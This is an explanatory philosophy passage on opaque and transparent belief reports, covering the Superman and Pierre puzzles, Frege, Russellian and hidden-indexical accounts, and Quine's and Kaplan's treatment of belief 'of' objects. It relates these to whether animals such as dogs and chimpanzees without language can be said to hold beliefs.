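# Opaque and transparent reports of belief, and what they can say about minds without language

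## Belief reports and creatures without language

A belief report is a sentence that states what someone or something believes, such as "Maria believes that the shop is shut" or "the dog believes that his master is home". In nearly all other sentences, replacing one name of a thing with another name of the same thing keeps a true sentence true. In a belief report, it can make the sentence false. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly, but she doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent, so replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" can make a report of her belief false. Philosophers call a report opaque if such a replacement can change whether it is true. A transparent report has the form "of x, S believes that it is F" and leaves open how S thinks of x.

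A speaker reporting an adult's belief can usually find out which name fits by asking. Dogs, chimpanzees and young infants cannot answer, and people have long disagreed about what goes on in their heads. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* recounts that René Descartes ranked the idea that animal souls resemble ours just behind atheism among the errors that lead weak minds astray. A century later, David Hume thought no truth more evident than that beasts have thought and reason. Since the 1970s, much of the dispute has concerned the narrower topic of belief, and whether a belief report about an animal can be true.

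### What a belief is

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be true, whether or not one is thinking about it. Most people believe that they have heads, though few ever dwell on it. The word does not imply doubt, as "I believe so" often does in everyday English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form of reports of belief and other attitudes as "S A that P", with a subject, an attitude and a clause beginning with "that". Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while someone else may doubt, fear or believe it. The verb gives the attitude, and the that-clause gives the content, which is what the belief represents as being so and hence what would make it true or false.

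On this picture a belief has a content and a role, which consists of the state's typical causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches four links that philosophers often count as part of the role. Looking at a red shirt in good light typically makes the looker believe that the shirt is red. Someone who believes that Q, and that if Q then P, typically comes to believe that P after reflecting on both. Someone who wants an outcome, and believes that an act would bring it about, typically comes to intend the act, unless a stronger desire gets in the way. Someone who believes that P will typically assert it when conditions favour a sincere answer. Only this last link plainly requires speech. Brian Loar, one of the few philosophers to spell out the links in detail, put more weight on perception and action than on inference and assertion. If he was right, a creature without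 language (an animal, infant or other agent that neither speaks nor understands a language) could have states with most of what makes a belief a belief.

Desires also have a role, but a different one from beliefs. Philosophers usually distinguish the two by direction of fit, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains. A belief ought to fit the world and is at fault when it does not, but a desire is not at fault for being unsatisfied.

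The same belief can lead to different actions, depending on what the believer wants. A man who believes that the sun is shining may go to the beach because he wants a tan, or stay indoors because he wants to avoid skin cancer. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, take this open-endedness to be the mark of belief, and they contrast it with two cases from animal behaviour. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest in response to the smell of oleic acid. If we know that an ant has registered the smell, we can predict roughly what it will do without knowing what else it registers or wants. The piping plover is a harder case. When a predator walks towards its nest, the bird fakes a broken wing, lures the predator away and then flies off. It can even learn that particular people are harmless. But this learning only changes what triggers the routine; once the bird classes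 something near the nest as a predator, it responds in the same way. Clever-looking behaviour and learning are therefore not enough for belief. Starzak and Newen's test is whether an animal can use one piece of information for several ends, including new ones, and they think that animals pass it to different degrees.

A belief's role explains very little without its content, though. If a dog is barking up a tree, it helps to know that the dog believes there is a squirrel in the tree and wants to catch it, but knowing only that the dog has a belief explains nothing about the barking. Whether a belief is true also depends on its content. The dog's belief is false, for example, if the squirrel has left the tree.

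### The man with the beer and the dog with the bone

The role half of this picture is enough for an argument that dogs have beliefs, which Stich sets out in detail in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979). He treats everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a rough theory of what causes behaviour, which could turn out to be false. According to the theory, deprivation and pain cause desires. Perception adds and removes beliefs. A dog that watches its master put a meaty bone in its dish will come to believe that there is a bone in the dish. Beliefs also produce further beliefs. If Fido believes that his master will open the door when he scratches at it, and that an open door will put a bone within reach, he may infer that scratching will get him the bone. Beliefs and desires together produce more specific desires, and the most specific ones, such as the desire to move a paw, cause movements.

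In Stich's main example, a man watches his wife stock the fridge with beer. Later that day he is snacking on crisps, remarks that he wants a beer and fetches one. Stich finds it hard even to imagine an explanation that leaves out what the man wanted and where he believed the beer to be. The example changes little if a dog replaces the man, a bone replaces the beer, and the remark is left out. The dog watched the bone go into the next room, and now that it is hungry, it walks straight to the spot. The same kind of explanation works for the dog, and a listener has the same kind of reason to accept it.

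An opponent can reply that a different theory might explain the dog's behaviour. Perhaps behaviourists will find one, or psychologists will describe the dog's information processing in terms that match nothing in our talk of beliefs. Stich grants that this is possible, though he thinks the behaviourist version only barely so. But he argues that people and the higher animals share an evolutionary history and behave alike in many ways, so it would be very surprising if a theory that did without beliefs for dogs could not be extended to people. He concludes, "If humans have beliefs, so do animals."

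The conclusion is only that the dog has beliefs if the man does, so a philosopher who denies that anyone has beliefs can accept every step. For everyone else, the weak point is the likeness between the two cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a standard objection to Hume, who also argued from animal behaviour, that very different processes can cause similar behaviour, as toy robotic dogs show. The objection does less damage to Stich, because he can appeal to shared ancestry and relies on a whole pattern of behaviour, whereas Hume's critics have a single resemblance in mind. Still, as the plover example shows, one trip to one bone proves little. The argument requires that the dog would have acted differently on the same information if it had wanted something else. It also requires the man's remark to be dispensable, and anyone who thinks that speech is what makes him a believer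 will reject that.

Stich weighed this argument against the difficulty of saying what the dog believes. On whether animals have beliefs, he ended by paraphrasing his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't."

Evidence about the role of belief in animals has improved since 1979. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested how chimpanzees respond when new evidence conflicts with what they already believe about where a reward is. ScienceAlert describes five experiments at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. In each, the experimenters hid a piece of apple in a box and let the chimpanzee choose a box. Seeing the apple go in, or seeing it through a clear side of the box, counted as strong evidence. A rattle from inside the box, or a few crumbs, counted as weak evidence. The chimpanzees kept their first belief when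 the evidence against it was weaker and gave it up when that evidence was stronger, as a formal model of rational belief revision predicts. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees explicitly represent and weigh evidence, which is a stronger claim than the choices alone establish. Even on a cautious reading, the chimpanzees did more than respond to a rattle in a fixed way. The experiments don't show how many ways chimpanzees can use the information, since every trial ended in choosing a box to get a piece of apple.

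### Terms, things and concepts

To say what a dog or a chimpanzee believes, a speaker has to choose words to fill in a that-clause. The reference of a term is the thing it picks out. Two terms co-refer if they pick out the same thing, and substitution is the replacement of a term in a sentence with a co-referring one. "Istanbul" and "Constantinople" co-refer because they name the same city. The sentence "Istanbul straddles two continents" is true, and it remains true if we substitute "Constantinople", because its truth depends on where the city lies, not on which name we use.

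Descriptions work the same way as names. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if Jill kicked the ball, and the ball was Davy's favourite birthday present, then Jill kicked Davy's favourite birthday present. This follows even if Jill knows nothing about the birthday, because how she thinks of the ball does not affect whether she kicked it. It may well affect what she believes, which is why the Superman story raises a problem and the Istanbul sentence does not.

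A concept is the component of a thought by which a thinker represents an individual, a property or a relation, roughly as a word is a component of a sentence. One reason to think that thoughts have components is that thinkers can rearrange them. Someone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi (both were ancient Chinese philosophers) can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a concept. On a lenient account, a dog has a concept of trees if it can reliably tell them from other things and act on the difference. On a strict account, it must also know a fair amount about trees, for instance that they have roots and need water. The disagreement matters because someone who says "the dog believes that the squirrel is in the tree" uses English words for squirrels and trees, and on the strict account the dog may have no matching concepts.

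### Three questions about animal belief

Discussions of animal belief often run together three questions that can have different answers.

- Does the creature have beliefs at all?
- Do its beliefs have a determinate content, so that it believes one thing rather than another?
- Can we state that content in our own words?

Stich describes a case in which someone has beliefs that we cannot state. A scientist in the distant future is explaining the accepted theory of her day to a class, and the theory is radically unlike anything now known. Nobody alive today could complete the sentence "she believes that ..." for her, but it would be perverse to conclude that she believes nothing. Her beliefs are presumably as definite as any scientist's, and we only lack the vocabulary to state them.

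Another case illustrates how someone can have a belief that is not determinate. Robert Stalnaker develops an example of Daniel Dennett's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a child learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" with hardly any understanding of what a doctor is. Years later, the child understands it fully. Stalnaker suggests that somewhere in between, it is best to say that the child half believes that Daddy is a doctor. New vocabulary would not help, because the right words are already available and it is unsettled only how far the child's state matches them.

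People predict what a cat will do by supposing that it believes there is a mouse in the house, and the predictions often come true. Couto (2022) separates two claims that are easy to confuse: that many creatures without language literally think, and that treating them as thinkers helps explain and predict what they do. The second claim does not establish the first, at least for anyone who takes belief to be more than a predictable pattern in behaviour. Dennett, however, holds that to have a belief is to behave in a way that such predictions capture, and he accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs.

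Confusing the questions is most harmful when it leads people to infer "the dog has no beliefs" from "we cannot say what the dog believes". Starzak and Newen point out that this inference requires the premise that we are justified in ascribing beliefs to animals only if we are justified in ascribing specific beliefs to them. If we are not justified in ascribing specific beliefs, it then follows that we are not justified in ascribing any. But this conclusion is only about our justification, and a dog could have beliefs that nobody is justified in ascribing to it. Starzak and Newen read Stich as drawing only this sceptical conclusion, and Donald Davidson, the American philosopher best known for denying thought to animals, as drawing the stronger one that animals lack beliefs. Couto argues that Davidson, too, drew only the sceptical conclusion.

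Two of the main arguments bear on whether animals have beliefs at all. One is Stich's comparison of the man and the dog. The other, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Davidson's main argument, is that a believer must have the concept of belief and that nobody can have this concept without language.

Davidson argues from holism that a belief is about a given thing only against a background of endless other beliefs about it. His argument bears on whether an animal's belief has a determinate content. Glock (2020) addresses the same issue in *Determinacy of content*, asking whether anything counts as an animal's believing one specific content rather than another.

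The remaining arguments concern the words we use to report beliefs. Davidson's "intensionality test" starts from the many different that-clauses that seem to fit one dog equally well. Stich argues that Fido lacks our concept of a bone, which bears on whether we can use "bone" to report what Fido believes. Beck (2019) questions how precisely our sentences can report animal thoughts, on the ground that the thoughts have a different structure. David Armstrong proposed in 1973 that reports of animal belief are transparent, which bears on how much a speaker commits to by choosing one of two terms that refer to the same thing.

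## The Superman case and why that-clauses resist substitution

Lois's belief about Superman is a problem for logic as well as for anyone trying to report it. Treat the story as fact, as philosophers usually do, and consider this inference:

1. Superman is Clark Kent.
2. Lois believes that Superman can fly.
3. So, Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly.

The first two lines are true and the third looks false. Lois would laugh at it.

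The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* states the rule behind the inference: from t₁ = t₂ and φ(t₁), infer φ(t₂). Here t₁ and t₂ are terms that refer to things, φ(t₁) is a sentence containing t₁, and φ(t₂) is the same sentence with t₂ in place of t₁. The rule causes no trouble if φ is "... straddles two continents" and the terms are "Istanbul" and "Constantinople". But if φ is "Lois believes that ... can fly", the rule seems to take us from two truths to a falsehood.

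Lois doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent, which explains why she never concludes, in those words, that Clark Kent can fly. It doesn't explain why the substitution rule fails, because we are the ones making the inference, and neither of our premises concerns what she knows about Superman's identity. The rule would also let us "prove" that she isn't ignorant of it. Lois realises that Superman is Superman. If we replace the second "Superman" with "Clark Kent", it follows that she realises that Superman is Clark Kent.

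### Names inside quotation marks

Sometimes it is obvious why substitution fails. "Istanbul" has eight letters, and Istanbul is Constantinople, but "Constantinople" has fourteen letters. Inside quotation marks, each name refers to a word rather than to the city. The two words are different, so the substitution rule does not apply.

W. V. Quine, the American philosopher who brought the problem into modern discussion, thought this case was a good model for belief reports. He suggested that "Superman" might not refer in the normal way after "Lois believes that" either. Quine called such positions referentially opaque, though philosophers now often call a report opaque without accepting his explanation. He also suggested that belief reports might contain a kind of quotation, so that Lois "believes-true" the English sentence "Superman can fly". He added that the believer need not speak English,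 or any language. We could say that a mouse that fears the cat "fears-true" an English sentence.

Quine never explained what it is to believe-true a sentence in a language one does not know. Suppose it means believing that the sentence is true in English. Then, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a Czech speaker who has never heard of English could not believe that Superman can fly. And someone who doesn't know the word "fly", but has been reliably told that "Superman can fly" is a true English sentence, would count as believing that Superman can fly. The mouse is worse off than the Czech speaker, since it has no beliefs about English sentences at all. Quine also considered saying that Lois believes the meaning of the sentence. That avoids the problem with the Czech speaker, but the quotation marks then no longer explain why substitution fails, because we still need to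 know whether "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" mean the same, which was the original problem.

### Why line 3 seems false

People usually accept line 2 and reject line 3 because Lois would accept one sentence and reject the other. They are relying on the disquotational principle, which Kripke (1979) stated in *A Puzzle About Belief*. Under this principle, if a normal speaker of English sincerely assents to "p" after reflection, she believes that p. A normal speaker uses the words in the standard way. "Sincerely" rules out lying and acting, and "after reflection" rules out slips. The sentence also cannot contain words like "you", since someone who assents to "You are wonderful" need not believe that whoever reads this is wonderful.

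Kripke also gave a stronger version, in which a speaker who is not reticent is disposed to assent to "p" if and only if she believes that p. If such a speaker refuses to assent to "p", we can infer that she does not believe that p.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* (2000) sets out two arguments against substitution on this basis. The first uses only the weaker principle. Lois assents to "Superman can fly" and to "Clark Kent cannot fly", so she believes that Superman can fly and that Clark Kent cannot. If substitution were valid, she would also believe that Clark Kent can fly, and her beliefs would contradict each other. But Lois is not irrational, and she would not find her mistake however hard she thought. The second argument uses the stronger principle. Lois won't assent to "Clark Kent can fly", so she doesn't believe that he can. But she believes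 that Superman can fly, so by substitution she does believe that Clark Kent can, and we contradict ourselves in reporting her beliefs.

### Frege: names that refer to ways of thinking

The German logician Gottlob Frege raised the problem in 1892 and offered a solution. He held that a name has a sense as well as a reference. The sense is a way of thinking of the thing named, or "mode of presentation". Perhaps the sense of "Superman" is something like the caped hero who flies, and that of "Clark Kent" the mild-mannered reporter at the Daily Planet. This explains why it would be news to Lois that Superman is Clark Kent, but not that Superman is Superman.

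This does not yet explain how line 2 can be true and line 3 false. According to Frege, whether a sentence is true depends on what its parts refer to. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" refer to the same man, so exchanging them should make no difference. Frege's answer was that words inside a that-clause refer to their usual senses. "Superman" therefore refers to a man in line 1 but to a way of thinking of him in line 2, and the inference depends on this ambiguity. The substitution rule still holds, because it covers only names that refer to the same thing, and inside the that-clause these two names do not. If Frege was right, a that-clause gives us the believer's way of thinking of a thing, and gives us the thing itself only through that way of thinking.

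Davidson thought it "plainly incredible" that words should refer to something different just because they follow "believes that". The behavior of pronouns supports his view. In "Galileo thought that the Earth moves, and it does move", "it" refers to the planet. The pronoun seems to get its reference from "the Earth", but in Frege's view "the Earth" refers here to a way of thinking about the planet, not to the planet itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not regard this as a serious threat to Frege's view, since his followers can keep senses and give up the claim that reference changes.

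A more damaging objection is that names may not have senses of the kind Frege needs. Many people have heard of Feynman and Gell-Mann but could say only that each was a leading physicist. Kripke observes that such people can still ask whether Feynman and Gell-Mann are one physicist or two. They can therefore treat two names differently while associating the same description with both, so a difference in descriptions can't be what generally stops substitution. People also think of the same person in different ways. It can be true that many people believe that Tom McKay will solve an important problem in physics, even if they share no single way of thinking of him.

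Some of Frege's defenders reply that a sense need not be a description. Perhaps we keep what we know about each thing in a mental file, and the sense of a name is "whatever this file is about". Someone with separate files for Feynman and Gell-Mann would then think of them in two different ways even if the files contained the same facts. I think this is the most promising repair because it fits Lois's mistake so well. She has two files on one man. But something has to determine whom a file is about. If a file is about whoever most of its information came from, critics ask why we need the file to explain what the name refers to.

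### Ways of thinking that the report does not name

Another of Quine's examples suggests how to keep Frege's insight without the change of reference. The painter Giorgione, whose nickname means roughly "Big George", was also called Barbarelli. The sentence "Giorgione is so-called because of his size" is true, but it becomes false if we replace "Giorgione" with "Barbarelli". Both names refer to the painter, but replacing one with the other changes what "so" refers to.

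Graeme Forbes, who wrote the encyclopedia article on Frege's problem, proposes that belief reports contain a silent "so" of this kind. Line 2 then means that Lois so-believes that Superman can fly, where "so" refers to the words "Superman can fly" and through them to a way of thinking. Mark Crimmins and John Perry argued in 1989 that no silent word is needed, because the conversation supplies the way of thinking. On their account, line 2 means that Lois believes of a certain man that he can fly, and does so by way of her "Superman" idea of him. Line 3 is false because it attributes the same belief to her by way of her "Clark Kent" idea.

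These are hidden-indexical accounts. An indexical is a word such as "here" or "now", whose reference depends on the context of use. A belief report's reference to a way of thinking also depends on context, but no pronounced word makes that reference. The names still refer to the man himself, so Davidson's objection does not apply. A that-clause conveys what the believer thinks about and, tacitly, how she thinks of it.

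The main objection is to the word "tacitly". I can sometimes say "2 + 2 = 4" to let you know that I am going to the shop, but nobody would think the sentence states that. Many philosophers want to trace everything a sentence states to some part of the sentence, because otherwise it is hard to distinguish what someone stated from what a listener inferred. Crimmins and Perry's account breaks this rule. Forbes's account follows it if his silent "so" exists, but it still requires names to have senses, so it faces the Feynman problem. It also treats believing that Lex Luthor is involved as an attitude to a way of thinking. That analysis doesn't work for every verb, since suspecting that Luthor is involved is not suspecting a proposition of anything.

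### The Russellian reply: true but misleading

Another option is to accept line 3. In 1904 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege that Mont Blanc itself, "in spite of all its snowfields", is part of what we assert when we say how high it is. On this view, a name contributes only the thing it names to what a sentence expresses. "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" therefore express the same proposition, so if Lois believes that Superman can fly, she also believes that Clark Kent can fly.

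Nathan Salmon worked out the best-known modern version in *Frege's Puzzle* (1986). He agrees that people can take one proposition in different ways, and analyses belief like this:

A believes p if and only if, for some way w of grasping propositions, A grasps p by means of w and BEL(A, p, w).

BEL is a relation between a person, a proposition and a way of grasping it. A person believes a proposition if she stands in this relation to it under at least one way of grasping it. Lois does so with the proposition that the man can fly when she grasps it in the way she associates with "Superman can fly", so she believes it, and line 3 is true. She also believes its negation, which she grasps in the way she associates with "Clark Kent cannot fly". Russellians argue that this doesn't make her irrational, because a person is irrational only if she believes a proposition and its negation in the same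 way.

They still have to explain why line 3 seems so plainly false. If I say that John is sober today, knowing that he is always sober, what I say is true but suggests that he often isn't. Salmon thinks that line 3 is misleading in the same way. It suggests that Lois would assent to "Clark Kent can fly", and because that suggestion is false, we wrongly conclude that the report is false too. If Salmon is right, a that-clause strictly tells us only what the believer thinks about and what she takes to be true of it, so it would be much easier to choose words for a dog's belief.

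We use belief reports to explain what people do. Suppose Lois needs some heavy boxes moved and Clark Kent is standing nearby with nothing to do. If I had told you that Lois believes that Clark Kent is immensely strong, you would expect her to ask him to move them, but she doesn't. You would have predicted her behavior correctly if I had said "Superman" instead of "Clark Kent", which is odd if both reports state the same fact.

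Russellians can reply that the reports suggest different things, and that we predict behaviour from those suggestions. But H. P. Grice, who developed the standard theory of how speakers suggest more than they say, held that listeners must be able to work out a suggestion from what the speaker literally said. Ordinary speakers have no idea that lines 2 and 3 have the same literal meaning, so it is hard to see how they could work out the suggestions from that meaning. David Braun, another Russellian, argues instead that explanations of behaviour hold only other things being equal, and that other things are not equal when someone takes one proposition in two ways without noticing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds "a whiff of the ad hoc" in this. The criticism is understandable, because Braun's exception depends on the same information about ways of thinking that his account keeps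 out of the report.

Stephen Schiffer raised a further difficulty. Most of us believe that Lois believes that Superman is strong, and also that she does not believe that Clark Kent is strong. If the Russellians are right, we too believe a proposition and its negation. Lois has an excuse, since she doesn't know that she is thinking of one man in two ways, but we know that Clark Kent is Superman. Salmon replied in *Illogical Belief* (1989) that the objection depends on unstated principles about belief and reasoning.

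Jennifer Saul found support for the Russellians in sentences that aren't about belief. "Clark Kent went into the phone booth, and Superman came out" sounds true, but it sounds wrong if we put "Superman" in both places. If our sense that substitution fails is unreliable here, it may also be unreliable for reports of what Lois believes. In *Intuition and the Substitution Argument*, Heck denies that the cases are parallel. On Heck's view, the only reason to think that the phone booth sentence can be true is that people say such things. For belief reports, there is an argument against substitution that starts from the claim that believing that Superman is allergic to kryptonite is a different belief from believing that Clark Kent is, and explaining why people talk as they do would not answer it.

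### Pierre and the two Londons

On all three accounts, the problem is about substitution. Kripke described a case that raises the same problem without any substitution. Pierre grows up in France and speaks only French. He hears about a famous distant city and says, "Londres est jolie." Later he moves to an ugly district of London that its residents rarely leave, and he learns English by talking to his neighbours, without translating from French. He assents to "London is not pretty". He doesn't realise that he is living in the city he calls "Londres", and he doesn't take back anything he said in French.

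To report Pierre's French belief in English, we also need the principle that if a sentence is true in one language, its translation into another is also true. The French version of disquotation gives us "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie", which translates as "Pierre believes that London is pretty". Applying disquotation to his English gives us "Pierre believes that London is not pretty".

So does Pierre believe that London is pretty? Kripke considers four answers and rejects them all.

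- We could disregard Pierre's French now that he lives in England. But then he has given up a belief, and he insists that he hasn't changed his mind about anything.
- We could disregard his English. But he speaks it just as his neighbours do, and we would say that they believe London is not pretty. If an electric shock wiped out all his memories of France, he would be exactly like them, and losing memories surely can't give him a new belief.
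- We could disregard both, and have both difficulties.
- We could respect both. Then Pierre has contradictory beliefs. But he could be a leading logician and still not discover his mistake by logic alone, because what he lacks is information.

The stronger disquotational principle makes things worse, because it leads us to contradict ourselves. Pierre will not assent to "London is pretty", so he doesn't believe that London is pretty. But he assents to "Londres est jolie", so he does believe it.

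Translation isn't essential to the puzzle either. Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and assents to "Paderewski had musical talent". Later he hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski. He has a low opinion of politicians' musical gifts and assumes this is someone else, so he assents to "Paderewski had no musical talent". The pianist and the prime minister were the same man. The case involves one name in one language, and we need only disquotation to report both that Peter believes Paderewski had musical talent and that Peter believes Paderewski had no musical talent.

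Kripke uses our ordinary practices to construct a "proof" that substitution is valid. Hebrew has two names for Germany, roughly "Ashkenaz" and "Germaniah". If translation preserves truth, we can translate a true Hebrew sentence containing "Ashkenaz" into English, then back into Hebrew using "Germaniah", and the result will be true, even if the sentence reports what somebody believes. But Kripke concludes that cases like Lois's strain our normal ways of reporting belief so much that we can't safely use them to infer anything about substitution or what names mean.

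A Russellian can say that Pierre believes both things and is perfectly rational, since he takes the two propositions in unrelated ways. A follower of Frege, or of the hidden-indexical accounts, can say that the question about Peter is incomplete until we know whether it concerns Paderewski the pianist or Paderewski the statesman. That seems to me a good answer for someone who wants to know what Peter thinks, but it doesn't fully answer Kripke, who wants a principle for when assent to "p" entitles us to report a belief that p, with no extra labels. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* takes the stricter view that we have no principled justification for attributing either belief to Pierre.

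In *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, Lewis (1981) accepts both reports and Pierre's consistency, but gives up the assumption that the words after "that" express exactly what Pierre believes. In an imagined world, the beautiful city the French talked about was Bristol, done up and renamed in honour of one Sir Ogdred Londer, while London itself decayed into a slum. Pierre would have heard and seen just what he actually did. If someone convinced him that he lived in this world, nothing would surprise him, except perhaps that he had been right about everything. Since London is ugly in this world, what Pierre has in mind can be true even if London is not pretty, so the proposition that London is pretty cannot be what he believes.

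Lewis also points out that someone could be exactly like Pierre psychologically but have no connection with our London, and so not believe that London is pretty. The report that Pierre believes London is pretty is therefore partly about his surroundings. If Lewis is right, the that-clause in a true belief report may not give the belief's content precisely, even when the believer is an adult who speaks two languages.

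### What decides between two that-clauses

In each of these cases, we choose between that-clauses mainly by asking what the believer would say. We reject line 3 because Lois would reject "Clark Kent can fly". Pierre is puzzling because he accepts a sentence in one language and rejects its translation in another. Descriptions work the same way. Clark Kent is an extraterrestrial who works at the Daily Planet, and Lois thinks that he likes her. Yet it seems false that she believes that the extraterrestrial who works at the Daily Planet likes her. She wouldn't put it that way, because she doesn't think that any extraterrestrials work there. And if she has never heard of Krypton, it doesn't seem true that she hopes someone born on Krypton will help her.

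The rival accounts tie belief reports to speech to different degrees. For Forbes, a report is true only if its that-clause corresponds to a sentence that the believer would use to express the belief. For Salmon, the choice of name doesn't affect whether the report is true, but it does convey that the believer would assent to the sentence in the that-clause. Frege's account also relies on speech, although it appears to do so the least, since a way of thinking about something need not be verbal. He identifies ways of thinking by the senses of words, and we learn that two names differ in sense by finding someone who accepts a sentence containing one name but doubts the same sentence with the other name in its place.

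Actions are evidence too. In Heck's version of the story, Lex Luthor keeps trying to expose Superman to kryptonite but never sneaks into the newsroom to hide some in Clark Kent's desk. Someone who had never heard Luthor speak could work out from this that he thinks of one man in two ways, but would find it much harder to work out which words to use in reporting his beliefs. For example, whether Luthor believes that the man born on Krypton is allergic to kryptonite depends on whether he knows where Superman was born, and his attacks might look the same either way. We could settle this by asking him, which we can't do with a dog.

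## The transparent form: believing of a thing that it is so-and-so

A speaker who can't ask a believer which name fits can avoid the choice by taking the name out of the that-clause. The speaker can say "Of Superman, Lois believes that he can fly" or, more naturally, "Superman is someone Lois believes can fly." We now use the name only to identify whom the belief is about, so we seem free to replace it. If Superman is someone Lois believes can fly, and Superman is Clark Kent, then Clark Kent is someone Lois believes can fly, even if she would deny it.

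It is harder to explain what makes such a report true. In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, Quine (1956) approached the question with an example about hunting. "Ernest is hunting lions" usually means that any lion will do, but it can also mean that Ernest is after one particular lion, perhaps a stray from a circus. "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" is ambiguous in the same way. Ralph may only think that there are spies, as most of us do, or there may be a particular person he believes to be a spy. Quine called the first sense notional and the second relational, and he thought the difference between them "vast".

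### Ralph and Ortcutt

Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and he thinks the man is a spy. He also vaguely knows of a grey-haired man, a pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. Ralph is sure this man is not a spy. The two are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Does Ralph believe Ortcutt to be a spy?

If that-clauses resist substitution, we can consistently report that Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy, and that he does not believe that the man seen at the beach is a spy. But Quine thought that, in that case, neither report relates Ralph to Ortcutt or to any other man. We would then have no way to say that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, and we need to be able to say such things.

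Quine's solution was to distinguish two forms of belief:

- Belief in a proposition relates a believer to a proposition. Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy.
- Belief of an object relates a believer, an object and an attribute, which is roughly a property. Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy.

In the second form, "Ortcutt" refers to the man in the ordinary way, and any other term for him can replace it without changing whether the report is true. Quine illustrates this with Tom, who believes that Cicero denounced Catiline. Cicero was also called Tully, but we can't infer that Tom believes that Tully denounced Catiline. But if Tom believes of Cicero that he denounced Catiline, then he believes it of Tully too. It also follows that there is someone of whom Tom believes it.

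Quine did not think the second form could be reduced to the first. Believing of Ortcutt that he is a spy is not the same as believing the proposition that Ortcutt is a spy. Quine counts "Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy" as true, but he counts "Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy" as false because Ralph would sincerely say "Bernard J. Ortcutt is no spy".

The inference from the first form to the second is called exportation, and Quine wrote that it "should doubtless be viewed in general as implicative". Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy so, by exportation, he believes of the man in the brown hat that he is a spy. That man is Ortcutt, so Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy. But Ralph also believes that the man seen at the beach is not a spy, and that man is Ortcutt too, so the same steps show that Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy. Quine accepted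 both conclusions but denied that they make Ralph's beliefs contradictory, because they don't imply that Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he both is and is not a spy. He didn't explain why they don't, except to remark that it would be undesirable if they did.

### Kaplan's analysis

David Kaplan supplied the explanation in *Quantifying In* (1968). Unlike Quine, he tried to define belief of an object in terms of the other kind. For convenience, he treated the other kind as a relation between a person and a sentence. His first attempt was roughly this:

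S believes of x that it is F if and only if S believes the sentence "α is F" for some name α that denotes x.

Here α (alpha) stands for an expression, not a person. "Name" includes descriptions, so α could be "the man in the brown hat".

This definition makes exportation valid. If Ralph believes the sentence "the man in the brown hat is a spy", then he believes a sentence that combines a name denoting Ortcutt with "is a spy". The definition also explains why Ralph is consistent. The two transparent reports are true because of different names, "the man in the brown hat" and "the man seen at the beach". For Ralph to believe of Ortcutt that he both is and is not a spy, one name would have to appear in both halves of a sentence he believes. If Ralph combines his two beliefs, he gets only "the man in the brown hat is a spy and the man seen at the beach is not", which is not contradictory.

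If Kaplan is right, someone with a belief about an object always thinks of the object in some way. A speaker who uses the transparent form states that the believer has some way of thinking of the object, without stating which.

### Lois again

Lois has met the same man in two guises, so exportation should be safe for both of her beliefs about him. The table shows how changing the name affects each kind of report.

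| Opaque report | With the other name | Transparent counterpart | With the other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lois believes that Superman can fly: true | Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly: seems false | Of Superman, Lois believes that he can fly: true | Of Clark Kent, Lois believes that he can fly: true |
| Lois believes that Clark Kent cannot fly: true | Lois believes that Superman cannot fly: seems false | Of Clark Kent, Lois believes that he cannot fly: true | Of Superman, Lois believes that he cannot fly: true |

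So Lois believes of this man that he can fly, and she also believes of him that he cannot. She is no more irrational than Ralph. The first report is true because she believes "Superman can fly", and the second because she believes "Clark Kent cannot fly". She does not believe "Superman can fly and Superman cannot fly", or the same sentence with "Clark Kent" in both places. The two reports are also consistent, because saying that she believes of him that he cannot fly does not deny that she believes of him that he can.

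But the transparent reports leave out what explained why Lois wouldn't ask Clark Kent to move her boxes. Suppose she is stranded on a roof and this man is standing next to her in a suit and glasses. She believes of him that he can fly, and she also believes of him that he can't. These reports give us no reason to expect her to ask him to fly her down rather than look for the stairs.

We can't recover this information by putting the name back. Lois believes of Clark Kent that he can fly, but it doesn't follow that she believes that Clark Kent can fly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this step from the transparent report to the opaque one "importation" and treats it as invalid. It also suggests that people tempted to accept the Superman inference may be hearing its belief reports as transparent.

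### The shortest spy

Kaplan soon found that his first definition made transparent reports true far too easily. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the example to a 1968 paper by Sleigh, and in Kaplan's version it goes as follows:

1. Ralph believes that there are spies, and that no two spies are exactly the same height.
2. So Ralph believes that the shortest spy is a spy.
3. There is in fact a shortest spy.
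4. By exportation, Ralph believes of the shortest spy that he is a spy.
5. So there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy.

Ralph doesn't suspect anybody. As Kaplan points out, the conclusion ought to interest the FBI, but Ralph's opinions about the heights of spies would not. Exportation has let us infer the relational sense from the notional one, which removes the vast difference between them.

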